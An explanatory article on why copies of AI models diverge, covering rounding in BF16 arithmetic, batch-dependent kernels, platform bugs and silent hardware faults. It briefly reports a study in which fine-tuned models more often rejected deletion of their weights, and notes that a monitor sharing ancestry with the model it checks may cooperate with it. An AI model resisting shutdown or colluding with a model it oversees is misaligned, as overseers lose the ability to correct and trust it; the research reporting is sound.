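# How noise, hardware faults and separate development make AI systems with a common origin diverge

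## What does it mean for copies of an AI to diverge?

Copies of an AI system diverge when they start from a common origin and come to respond differently. The origin may be one file copied onto two computers, or only a written description that two teams turned into software independently. Engineers care about divergence because they want repeatable results. It also matters for safety because a developer tests a few copies of a system and then runs very many, and some safeguards use one copy to check another's work. The known causes include rounding in arithmetic, failing chips, garbled messages, learning in isolation and independent construction. Many of the resulting differences change a single answer and have no lasting effect. It is harder to say whether they can also leave two systems with different beliefs about the world or different values, because the answer depends on several terms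 that people often use loosely.

### Weights, contexts and instances

Most of the evidence concerns neural networks, especially large language models, which take in text and produce text. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, determine how it responds, and a large model has billions of them. A training run gives the weights random starting values, feeds the network examples in a random order, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's error. Computers derive these random choices from a single number, the random seed, so a second run with the same seed starts from the same weights and uses the examples in the same order.

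Developers then usually freeze the weights and put the network to use, a phase called inference. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it either takes the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the new token to the context, which is the text the model takes as input, and repeats the process. The context also holds the user's question and any instructions or documents, and it affects the model's behaviour without changing the weights. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own inputs and history.

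Instances with identical weights have the closest common origin. Networks from separate training runs on the same code and data are less closely related, and their weights differ if the seeds do. Systems that share only a specification, a statement of what the software must do, are more distant still. Engineers sometimes create such systems deliberately through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the finished system takes a vote among the results. Language models from competing companies may share even less, perhaps only the world and the public text about it.

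Real systems often fall between the grades. In the 2024 post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, Hebbar and colleagues distinguish models that descend from one pretraining run (the long first stage of training) from models with identical weights. A developer can fine-tune one pretrained model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) into a programming assistant and, separately, into a monitor for that assistant. The two then share an ancestor but have different weights. The post treats shared ancestry as a safety matter because models with a common training history are more likely to share a hidden flaw and may find it easier to cooperate.

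### Where a difference enters

Differences between AI systems can arise during construction, through the design, the data or the random seed. Later, a memory chip can alter a number in the stored weights. During computation, even working hardware may round results differently from one run to the next, and the software draws tokens at random. Engineers call it nondeterminism when the same model gives different results on the same input. Two copies can also receive different information about the same event through sensors and messages. Copies that continue learning after release, whether by fine-tuning or by keeping notes, learn from different experiences.

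Noise is random variation in a system that works as its makers intended. A fault is a departure from that intention. The simplest fault is a bit flip, in which a stored or transmitted 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Flipping the leading bit of the eight-bit number 3, for example, turns it into 131. Hardware can detect and repair many such changes using error-correcting codes, which are extra bits stored or sent with the data. If hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error, the failure is called silent data corruption. Design differences can make two programs disagree without noise or a fault. Both can work exactly as their programmers intended but give different results because the programmers interpreted the specification differently.

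The remedy depends on the cause of the divergence. Repeating a question many times averages out random noise in the answers, but it does not correct a damaged weight, which affects every computation that uses it until someone reloads the file. Reloading does not remove a difference of design. Even teams that work independently can make the same mistake, so that their systems fail on the same input for the same reason, which is called a common-mode failure. Agreement among copies is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their errors were independent.

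### What counts as one AI

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, made up of about 47,000 genetically identical trees on a single root system. Each tree looks like an individual, because the others stay standing if it is felled, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. Kulveit argues that AI systems pose a similar puzzle, because "the AI" can mean the counterpart in one conversation, the set of weights behind all such conversations, or a family of successive models that share a name and a roughly constant character. He adds stranger candidates, since one set of weights can support several characters, depending on the instructions in the context, and fine-tuning could probably rebuild a character on other weights.

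Suppose two chats with the same model give opposite answers about whether a bridge is safe. If each conversation is a separate AI, two AIs disagree, but if the AI is the weights, one AI contradicts itself. If the AI is a whole family of models, even a retrained successor that gives a new answer is the same AI, revised. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours something close to the first view. He identifies the thing a user talks to with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not with the abstract model or the hardware. Glukhov (2026), in *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, doubts that there is a fact about whether two models are the same. A retrained or compressed model may count as the same as the original by its behaviour but different by its structure, so anyone who calls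 two systems the same should state the criterion.

Training can also give a model its own criterion for what counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five models on short dialogues that stated, without wishes or value judgements, what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the family, the goal or the preferences. They then described to each model a second deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences. The original models called it themselves in fewer than 1% of responses, compared with 70% after training on the weights definition and 0% after training on the instance definition. Models trained on the weights definition also rejected the deletion of their weights 45 percentage points more often than before, but they approved a shutdown in 74% of decisions when an identical copy would take over. These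 were multiple-choice scenarios, and the models might respond differently to a real shutdown. Still, a modest amount of further training gave copies of one model different stances on their own replacement.

For most purposes the least confusing course is to compare instances and to say which weights, code, data or specification they share.

### Beliefs and values from the outside

A belief here is the probability a system assigns to a claim, judged by its answers and choices. A value is a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes to others across many situations. Both definitions concern behaviour and follow interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally on them, predicts its actions well enough. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether anything more lies behind the behaviour.

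Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test. They put 16 different questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the hidden culprit in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The method assumes that one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision the assumption takes the form

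logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants α and β describe how the model responds to that type of question, and because β is positive a higher belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weak models were much less predictable.

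In the same study, Smolin and Wilder gave the same case to instances with identical weights, using two models that were not among the strongest. Each instance wrote out some reasoning, and they then asked it several times for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the instances had written. The instances still resembled one another, since answers from one usually helped to predict another's. But a chance difference in early text was enough to change the stated probability, even when the weights and evidence were the same.

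Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that it has anything to do with belief, as Smolin and Wilder concede. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends against them the modest position that people can attribute beliefs to language models as they do to animals, without supposing that those beliefs work like a human's. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask, among other things, whether the outputs of such models are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals, and find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Researchers studying divergence can mostly postpone the metaphysical questions, but they have to address stability, because two copies cannot differ in a value that neither of them has.

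The evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that large models show coherent preferences when they must choose between pairs of statements. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this claim by writing each statement in seven versions, from the least to the most worth choosing, and having models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should pick a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. Across 16 model configurations, 77.2% of the curves showing how often a model chose each version had a significant trend, but only 59.5% never fell between the first version and the seventh. This second test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% fails a whole curve. The models had not simply misread the scale, because they nearly always picked the stronger version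 when choosing between two versions of the same statement.

If two copies differ on a single choice, that is poor evidence that their values differ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found choices that made economic sense but still shifted with irrelevant features, such as an option's position in the list. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the outcomes a model ranks highly and how it acts when good work would bring them about.

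### Measuring the difference

The strictest measure compares two files or outputs bit by bit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that engineers can make a language model's output bit-for-bit identical across repeated runs, though doing so has drawbacks. This measure is too strict for judging meaningful divergence. Glukhov points out that swapping two units inside a network, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, produces a different file that computes the same function. Behavioural tests can show that two systems differ but can't prove that they are the same, because the systems may agree on every question in a test and disagree on the next one.

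For text, a natural measure of divergence is the position of the first token at which two answers differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also compares token probabilities, which may shift between runs without changing any visible word. Tokens after the first difference reveal little about the original cause, because each copy is by then continuing a different text, and *LLM-42* (2026) notes that every later token may differ as a result. *MarginGate* (2026) therefore counted only steps at which the preceding text was still identical. When a server handled a request together with varying numbers of others, between 0.3 and 1.3% of these steps produced a different token. If every step carried an independent risk of 0.5%, the first split would come after 200 tokens on average, and long answers run to thousands. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*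 (2026) compared different types of graphics processor (the chips that run most models) and found that, among answers that did split, the split came after 65 to 208 tokens on average.

Two answers can part at the 65th token and reach the same conclusion in other words. The disagreement rate ignores wording and gives the share of questions on which the conclusions differ. It has a trap of its own, because copies that mostly give the same answer will often agree by luck. Take two copies that each say yes to 90% of questions and agree on 95%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say no 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which already makes 82% agreement. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

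κ = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.13 / 0.18 ≈ 0.72.

In 1,000 questions, the first copy says no 100 times, and the second says no to only 75 of those 100. If "no" means "this action is unsafe", the second copy doesn't give a quarter of the warnings that the first gives, even though the two agree on 95% of all the questions.

### Two tests

For any cause of divergence, it matters whether the difference lasts and whether it affects beliefs or values or only single answers. To test whether it lasts, one can start both copies again with a clean context and repeat the question. If the difference disappears, it was transient. To test whether it affects beliefs or values, one has to ask about the same matter in many ways, with the options in different orders, and measure how often the two copies disagree with each other and how often each disagrees with itself. Only disagreement between the copies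 in excess of their disagreement with themselves is evidence of a difference between them.

A temporary difference can also become a lasting one. Many systems let instances save notes that later instances read, and Hebbar and colleagues observe that when the weights stay fixed, this kind of memory may be the only place where an AI's knowledge and plans can develop. If an instance samples an unlikely token, reasons its way to an unusual conclusion and records it as established, every instance that reads the note starts from that conclusion.

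## Why do identical copies differ when the hardware works?

Two instances with the same weights and prompt often write different texts, even on chips that work perfectly and under greedy decoding, which has no random step. The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so an addition can lose a little of the result, and the loss depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. That order changes with circumstances a user can't see, such as how many other people are using the same server.

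### Rounding

Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which is scientific notation in binary. Some of the bits, called the mantissa, hold the leading digits, and others hold the scale. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difference between identical copies to BF16's mantissa, which has only 7 bits. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has 10 mantissa bits, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23 but takes twice the memory.

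Between 256 and 512 the numbers available in BF16 lie 2 apart, so the format has a 256 and a 258 but no 257. If a chip adds 1 to 256, the exact result falls halfway between two available numbers, and the usual rule for ties sends it down to 256. Adding another 1 has the same effect. If the chip adds the two 1s first, nothing is lost:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. Using more bits reduces the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order in BF16 but not in FP32, while the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order in both.

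A neural network mostly computes long sums, often of thousands of products each. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, point out that chips usually keep the running total of such a sum in FP32, so the sum loses much less precision than the example with 256 suggests. But a model running in BF16 rounds the total to that format before passing it on. Two totals that differ only in their last FP32 digit can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the next layer then receives inputs a full BF16 step apart.

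### Why the order changes

A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once. Some kernels (the routines that carry out single operations on the chip) add up the cores' results in order of arrival. One such kernel is common in training, but generating text doesn't normally require any of them. A popular explanation attributes nondeterminism to this kind of addition, because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, as do Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*. Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that it is wrong for language models. When he multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result matched the first bit for bit.

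Horace He attributed the differences to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch because this uses the chip more efficiently, and the kernels change their method with the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can calculate the whole sum for one request. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals, which groups the same numbers differently. To demonstrate the effect, He multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, with inputs from −1,000 to 1,000 and single products as large as a million. Each calculation gave its own result consistently when he repeated it.

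Someone who knew every request on the server could therefore predict its output exactly, but each user knows only their own request, so the output looks random to them. The same holds for servers that use other kinds of chip. Besides changes in batch size, the sums can be regrouped because servers often process a long text in pieces and store intermediate results for reuse. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens needs four blocks to process 128 tokens together, but five to process 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones separately.

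Another cause of differences is that large models don't fit on one chip and have to be split across several. The usual method is tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of the weight matrices. For some layers, each chip computes part of every sum, and the chips then add their parts together. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result. In BF16, 256 + 1 + 1 comes to 256 on a single chip working from left to right, but to 258 if one chip holds the 256 and another adds the two 1s first. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 30 competition mathematics problems with a fixed random seed. They used 12 set-ups, combining four numbers of GPUs with three batch sizes, and got an average of 12 different texts per problem. With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, the average fell only to about 8, because the number of GPUs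 still affected the output.

The type of chip also affects the results, because different processors have different instructions for multiplying matrices. But chips seem to be similarly noisy. *Beyond Reproducibility* reports almost the same amount of variation on three Nvidia processors and one from Huawei.

Developers run networks through software frameworks, which use different kernels and divide the work differently. Zhang and colleagues gave the same text to a model with identical weights in vLLM, a framework for generating text, and in FSDP, one for training. The two frameworks assigned different probabilities to the same tokens. Outside the laboratory, the gaps can be larger. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that served the model Kimi K2, in which the tool use of some vendors' versions was only 61 to 72% similar to that of a reference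 version. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. A vendor may also have introduced a bug or compressed the weights to save memory.

### From a rounding error to a different text

Token probabilities come from scores called logits. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Suppose two words have scores of 10.03 and 10.02 before rounding to BF16. Both round to 10, and the software breaks the tie by choosing whichever word comes first in its list. If a different order of addition raises the second score to 10.04, it rounds to 10.0625, and the software chooses the second word.

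Yuan and colleagues describe two runs whose answers to the same question diverged at one word. At that point, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the gap between their scores, so the gap shrank from about 0.125, or two BF16 steps, to almost zero.

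Most tokens are much safer than that. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)),

where z₁ and z₂ are the scores. A small error δ in the gap between them changes p by roughly p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.0625 that is 1.6 percentage points at p = 50%, but only 0.06 points at p = 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* confirms the pattern for four models on four types of chip. The experiment ran each of ten exam questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions and tracked the ten most probable tokens at each step until the texts parted. The scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, whereas those between about 20 and 80% moved noticeably. Models with 270 million and 12 billion weights were about equally noisy.

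The same study found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. This disagreement is unresolved, but the two may have measured different things. Yuan and colleagues spread their models over two or four GPUs and compared different batch sizes, whereas the later study used one GPU and compared runs at the same batch size.

*LLM-42* compared an 8-billion-weight model's answers when each request ran alone on a server with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they almost never agreed again for more than a few tokens at a stretch.

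Thinking Machines Lab gave a much larger model, with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 outputs and "New York City" in 8.

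### How much the answers change

The Feynman texts diverge at a choice of words. Yuan and colleagues tested whether conclusions change as well by giving mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

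| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0 |

The effect was largest in the reasoning models, presumably because a longer text contains more near-ties. The length of their answers also had a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens in BF16. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of the first model's texts differed at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

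Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 9 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the set of 500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, so although most of the texts changed, the changes largely cancelled out in the score. The variation on AIME is a serious problem for a researcher who claims a two-point improvement from a single run, but it is much weaker evidence that one set-up is better at mathematics than another.

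### Noise and deliberate randomness

Most chat services sample their tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Developers include this randomness deliberately and can make it repeatable by fixing the seed. Rounding noise is an unintended effect of the implementation, and it remains when the temperature is zero or the seed is fixed.

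Sampling usually has a much larger influence than rounding. In the case of "know" and "have", an instance sampling at random would write "have" 44% of the time using the first set of probabilities and 47% using the second, so rounding barely altered the odds. Greedy decoding turned that small shift into a complete switch because it always takes the most probable word, even if the difference is tiny. Rounding can reverse the order of two words with similar probabilities, whereas changing the temperature makes the top word more or less dominant but doesn't change the ranking.

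Karvonen and colleagues experimentally separated differences caused by random sampling from those caused by the computation. Many frameworks sample by adding a random number, generated from a seed, to each possible token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If a company and an outside checker use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so any remaining differences come from the computation. Over 98% of tokens matched, and where they didn't, there were typically only two or three alternatives. Because ordinary computation caused so little variation, the checker could recognise a model with compressed weights almost without error from 300 tokens of output.

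### When the platform is at fault

Ordinary rounding noise is small and has no obvious direction, but software faults can produce larger differences between copies of one model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs), and two of the bugs affected only TPU servers.

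One was a configuration mistake on those servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply.

In the second TPU bug, Claude computed its token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into chip instructions, moved some operations to FP32, which rounds less, to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration. Engineers had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. When they corrected the precision and removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes, and the symptoms changed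 depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

The remaining bug sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, some people kept getting worse answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

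For several weeks, the model's behavior depended on where it ran, even though its weights hadn't changed and the chips weren't defective. A developer who tests a model on one platform can't assume the results carry over to another.

### Making the output repeatable

The simplest remedy is to compute everything in FP32, but according to Yuan and colleagues this takes twice the memory and twice the time. As a compromise, they store the weights in BF16 and convert them to FP32 only when they are needed for a calculation. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers still differed between set-ups.

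Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests the server is handling. With them, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because they don't switch to the best method for each batch size. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on a first repeatable version and 42 seconds on an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used framework, adopted the approach within weeks.

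Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent differences caused by changing the number of chips. Zhang and colleagues solved that problem by always adding numbers in pairs, following one fixed tree. Dividing the model among more chips changes which chip handles each branch, but not the shape of the tree. In their test, the 12 set-ups that had produced 12 different texts all produced the same one. Used with batch-invariant kernels, the method took 22 to 63% longer than ordinary BF16.

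*LLM-42* proposes a method called verified speculation, which relies on the observation that rounding rarely changes a token. The server first writes a few dozen tokens in the fast, unrepeatable way. It then feeds them back through the model in a pass of fixed size, in which the additions always follow the same order, and compares the results. If the tokens agree, the server releases them to the user. At the first disagreement, it keeps the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, because the original ones could carry small errors forward. Checking is fast because a model can process existing text in parallel but must write new text one token at a time.

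Verified speculation also lets a server apply the check only for users who ask for it. The test system generated 931 tokens a second when it handled eleven requests with no guarantee of repeatability. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, batch-invariant kernels slowed all of them, reducing the total to 415 tokens a second. With verified speculation, the total was 911. The tests used a single model with 8 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for the largest systems.

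*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making language models give identical outputs on every run. A model assigns different probabilities to a range of possible answers, and according to the paper, a system that always returns the same one hides the rest. Someone who tests a model once per question under greedy decoding may never see a dangerous answer that it would otherwise give one time in a hundred. The paper favors keeping meanings and the proportions of different answers stable across repeated runs over producing identical bits.

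The warning about testing is sound, but it applies more to greedy decoding than to repeatable arithmetic. With batch-invariant kernels, a tester can sample a thousand answers with a thousand seeds and later reproduce any one of them exactly. All the variety then comes from the model's probabilities and none from server traffic. However, the paper's claim that repeatable output makes a successful attack easier to repeat is a valid argument against fixed seeds in public services.

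Karelin and colleagues suggest that unrepeatable noise may help language models behave in a lifelike and creative way. They also propose that randomness plays no constructive part if removing it doesn't affect the system's behaviour. By this test, rounding noise plays no constructive part on current evidence, because models with repeatable arithmetic still work normally and deliberate sampling can supply whatever variety a user wants.

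### Near-ties and beliefs

None of these experiments measured beliefs or values directly by asking about one matter in many ways, so the evidence on them is indirect. The Feynman texts differed in a harmless way. Queens is part of New York City, and the 8 instances that wrote "New York City" show no sign of believing anything different from the other 992. In the mathematics experiments, however, copies reached different answers. If this was because the copies stably "knew" different things, the differences should remain after averaging.

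Rounding differences don't appear to make any set-up persistently more accurate than the others. Yuan and colleagues also ran the AIME problems with random sampling, in six set-ups that combined two numbers of GPUs with three batch sizes. They averaged 64 attempts at each problem. For the model that had varied most under greedy decoding, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups was only 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Chance in the sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points with that many attempts. The greater precision of FP32 didn't reduce the variation. Rounding seems to affect which answer a model gives from among those its weights already made likely.

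Such a selection can still matter, for example when a model gives nearly equal probability to a command being safe or unsafe. A rounding error can then make one instance call the command safe and another call it unsafe, and each may write several paragraphs defending its answer. Smolin and Wilder's experiment showed that chance differences in written reasoning change the probability an instance later states. By the behavioural definition, two such instances have different beliefs until the conversation ends. With a clean context, both again give the two answers nearly equal probability.

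Some causes of rounding differences, however, are permanent. Two copies that always run on different numbers of chips, say four and two, may always break a particular tie in opposite ways, and restarting them wouldn't remove the disagreement. This would amount to a difference in values only if the ties fell in a consistent direction over many questions, such as towards caution. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect that, although these studies didn't look for it.

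Rounding can have lasting effects if it changes something that persists, such as saved notes or, through training, a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They often generate the answers in one framework and adjust the weights in another. The standard calculation assumes that both frameworks assign the same probabilities to the text, but rounding can make them differ. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this mismatch, its performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with a statistical correction, and also when the two frameworks agreed to the last bit. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of a small model on school mathematics in three ways. The copies ended with different weights, and their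 accuracy was 60% with ordinary BF16, 68% with batch-invariant kernels and 73% with exact agreement between the frameworks. These results show differences in ability, and neither group tested whether the models' beliefs or values had changed too.

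## What do undetected hardware faults do to a model?

Rounding makes identical copies differ even on chips that work correctly. A defective chip can return a result that is plainly wrong, such as 13 for 3 × 4. If the chip raises no error signal, the software continues with the wrong number. This is called silent data corruption. Most of these errors have little visible effect because they change only a few of the billions of numbers in a computation. But during training, even a small error can become part of the weights, and in rare cases an error ruins the model.

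### Causes

Chip makers test their products before selling them, but the tests catch only 95 to 99% of the defects that cause silent errors, according to an Infobae report on research at the University of Athens. Some chips also work properly at first and deteriorate with age. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds that heat and heavy use make errors more likely and that a defect may be permanent or may come and go. A chip can therefore pass a short test and return wrong results later under a full load.

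A radiation particle that strikes a chip can flip a bit without damaging the chip, so the next calculation comes out right. Engineers call this a transient fault.

### How often silent errors occur

On the ground, defective chips seem to matter far more than radiation. ZenML's summary of Meta's reliability research gives a rate of about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. Infobae reports the same rate of silent faults for the ordinary processors of Meta, Google and Alibaba. Nobody knows the true rate, because unnoticed errors can't be counted.

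If one chip in a thousand is defective and defects are independent, the chance that a group of N chips contains no defective one is 0.999 to the power N. For a server with 8 chips, that is 99.2%. Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3 in 2024. A group of that size would contain about 16 defective chips on average, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in ten million.

Developers' training reports give a rough idea of how often such chips cause trouble. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. Meta attributed 6 unplanned interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3. That was 1.4% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in that period, a total reported in Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training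 of its Gemini models every week or two.

When an interruption stops training, the engineers return to the last saved copy of the weights. A silent error doesn't stop training by itself, so it is counted only if someone notices its effects and traces them to a chip. Meta's 6 cases are therefore a minimum.

Many interruptions at Prometheus, Meta's training cluster in Ohio, did not involve a broken chip, since a poor connection can also force a restart. Meta described the cluster on October 19, 2026. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reports that Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that Meta plans to expand it to about a million. According to ServerNews, there were at first about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips. Meta reduced this to about 11 over the following year and aims for 2. It tests the links between chips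 before using them, monitors them continuously, and keeps 8 of every 72 chips in reserve.

A chip that returns a wrong number without signalling an error doesn't interrupt anything, so the 99% drop doesn't imply that silent errors became rarer. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, a cluster of a million will contain about 1,000 that can corrupt a calculation.

### What one flipped bit does

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit it is. Besides its seven mantissa bits, a BF16 number has one bit for its sign and eight for its exponent, which sets the scale. The value is

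(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128),

where s is the sign bit and E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers. For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 and M is 0. The table shows what it becomes after different flips.

| Bit that flips | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.504 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
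| Sign | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The change from 0.5 to 0.504 is a single BF16 step, no larger than an ordinary rounding difference. A change to −0.5 or almost zero is serious for that weight, but a large model has billions of others. The change in the last row is more serious for the model because a network adds up thousands of products at a time, and one term near 10³⁸ outweighs all the others.

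Flipping an exponent bit worth 2^j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit held a 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit held a 1. The highest exponent bit is worth 2⁷ = 128, and it holds a 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights. Flipping it multiplies those numbers by 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For weights between 1 and 2, the result is outside the range of the format, and the chip treats it as infinity or as NaN ("not a number"), a marker for an invalid result. NaN spreads to every later calculation that uses it, so a developer is much more likely to notice this flip than a reversed sign.

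### Protected memory

The simplest error-correcting code stores every bit three times and takes a vote. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The vote fails only if at least two of the three copies are wrong. With p = 0.01, the probability of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03%.

Three copies reduce the error rate by a factor of more than 30, and five copies reduce it to about 0.001%. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently. If one fault damages all three in the same way, the vote gives the wrong answer.

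Tripling the memory of a large model would be very expensive. Memory chips instead use codes that need fewer extra bits. Each check bit covers a different, overlapping group of data bits, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the bit that flipped. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. These codes can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but Altenbernd and colleagues warn that three or more flips in the same block can go undetected.

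Error-correcting memory also doesn't prevent mistakes made during a calculation. If a chip calculates that 3 × 4 = 13, the memory correctly stores and returns 13. Some of the paths that carry numbers inside a computer are also unprotected. Silent corruption therefore remains a problem even in data centres that use error-correcting memory.

### Training on defective machines

Researchers usually study silent errors by simulating them, because data centres remove defective machines from service when they find them. Ma and colleagues, of Harvard and Amazon, instead studied 15 real servers, lent by a cloud provider, that had failed the provider's tests because of silent errors. Some of these had worked correctly at first and began to fail after use in training.

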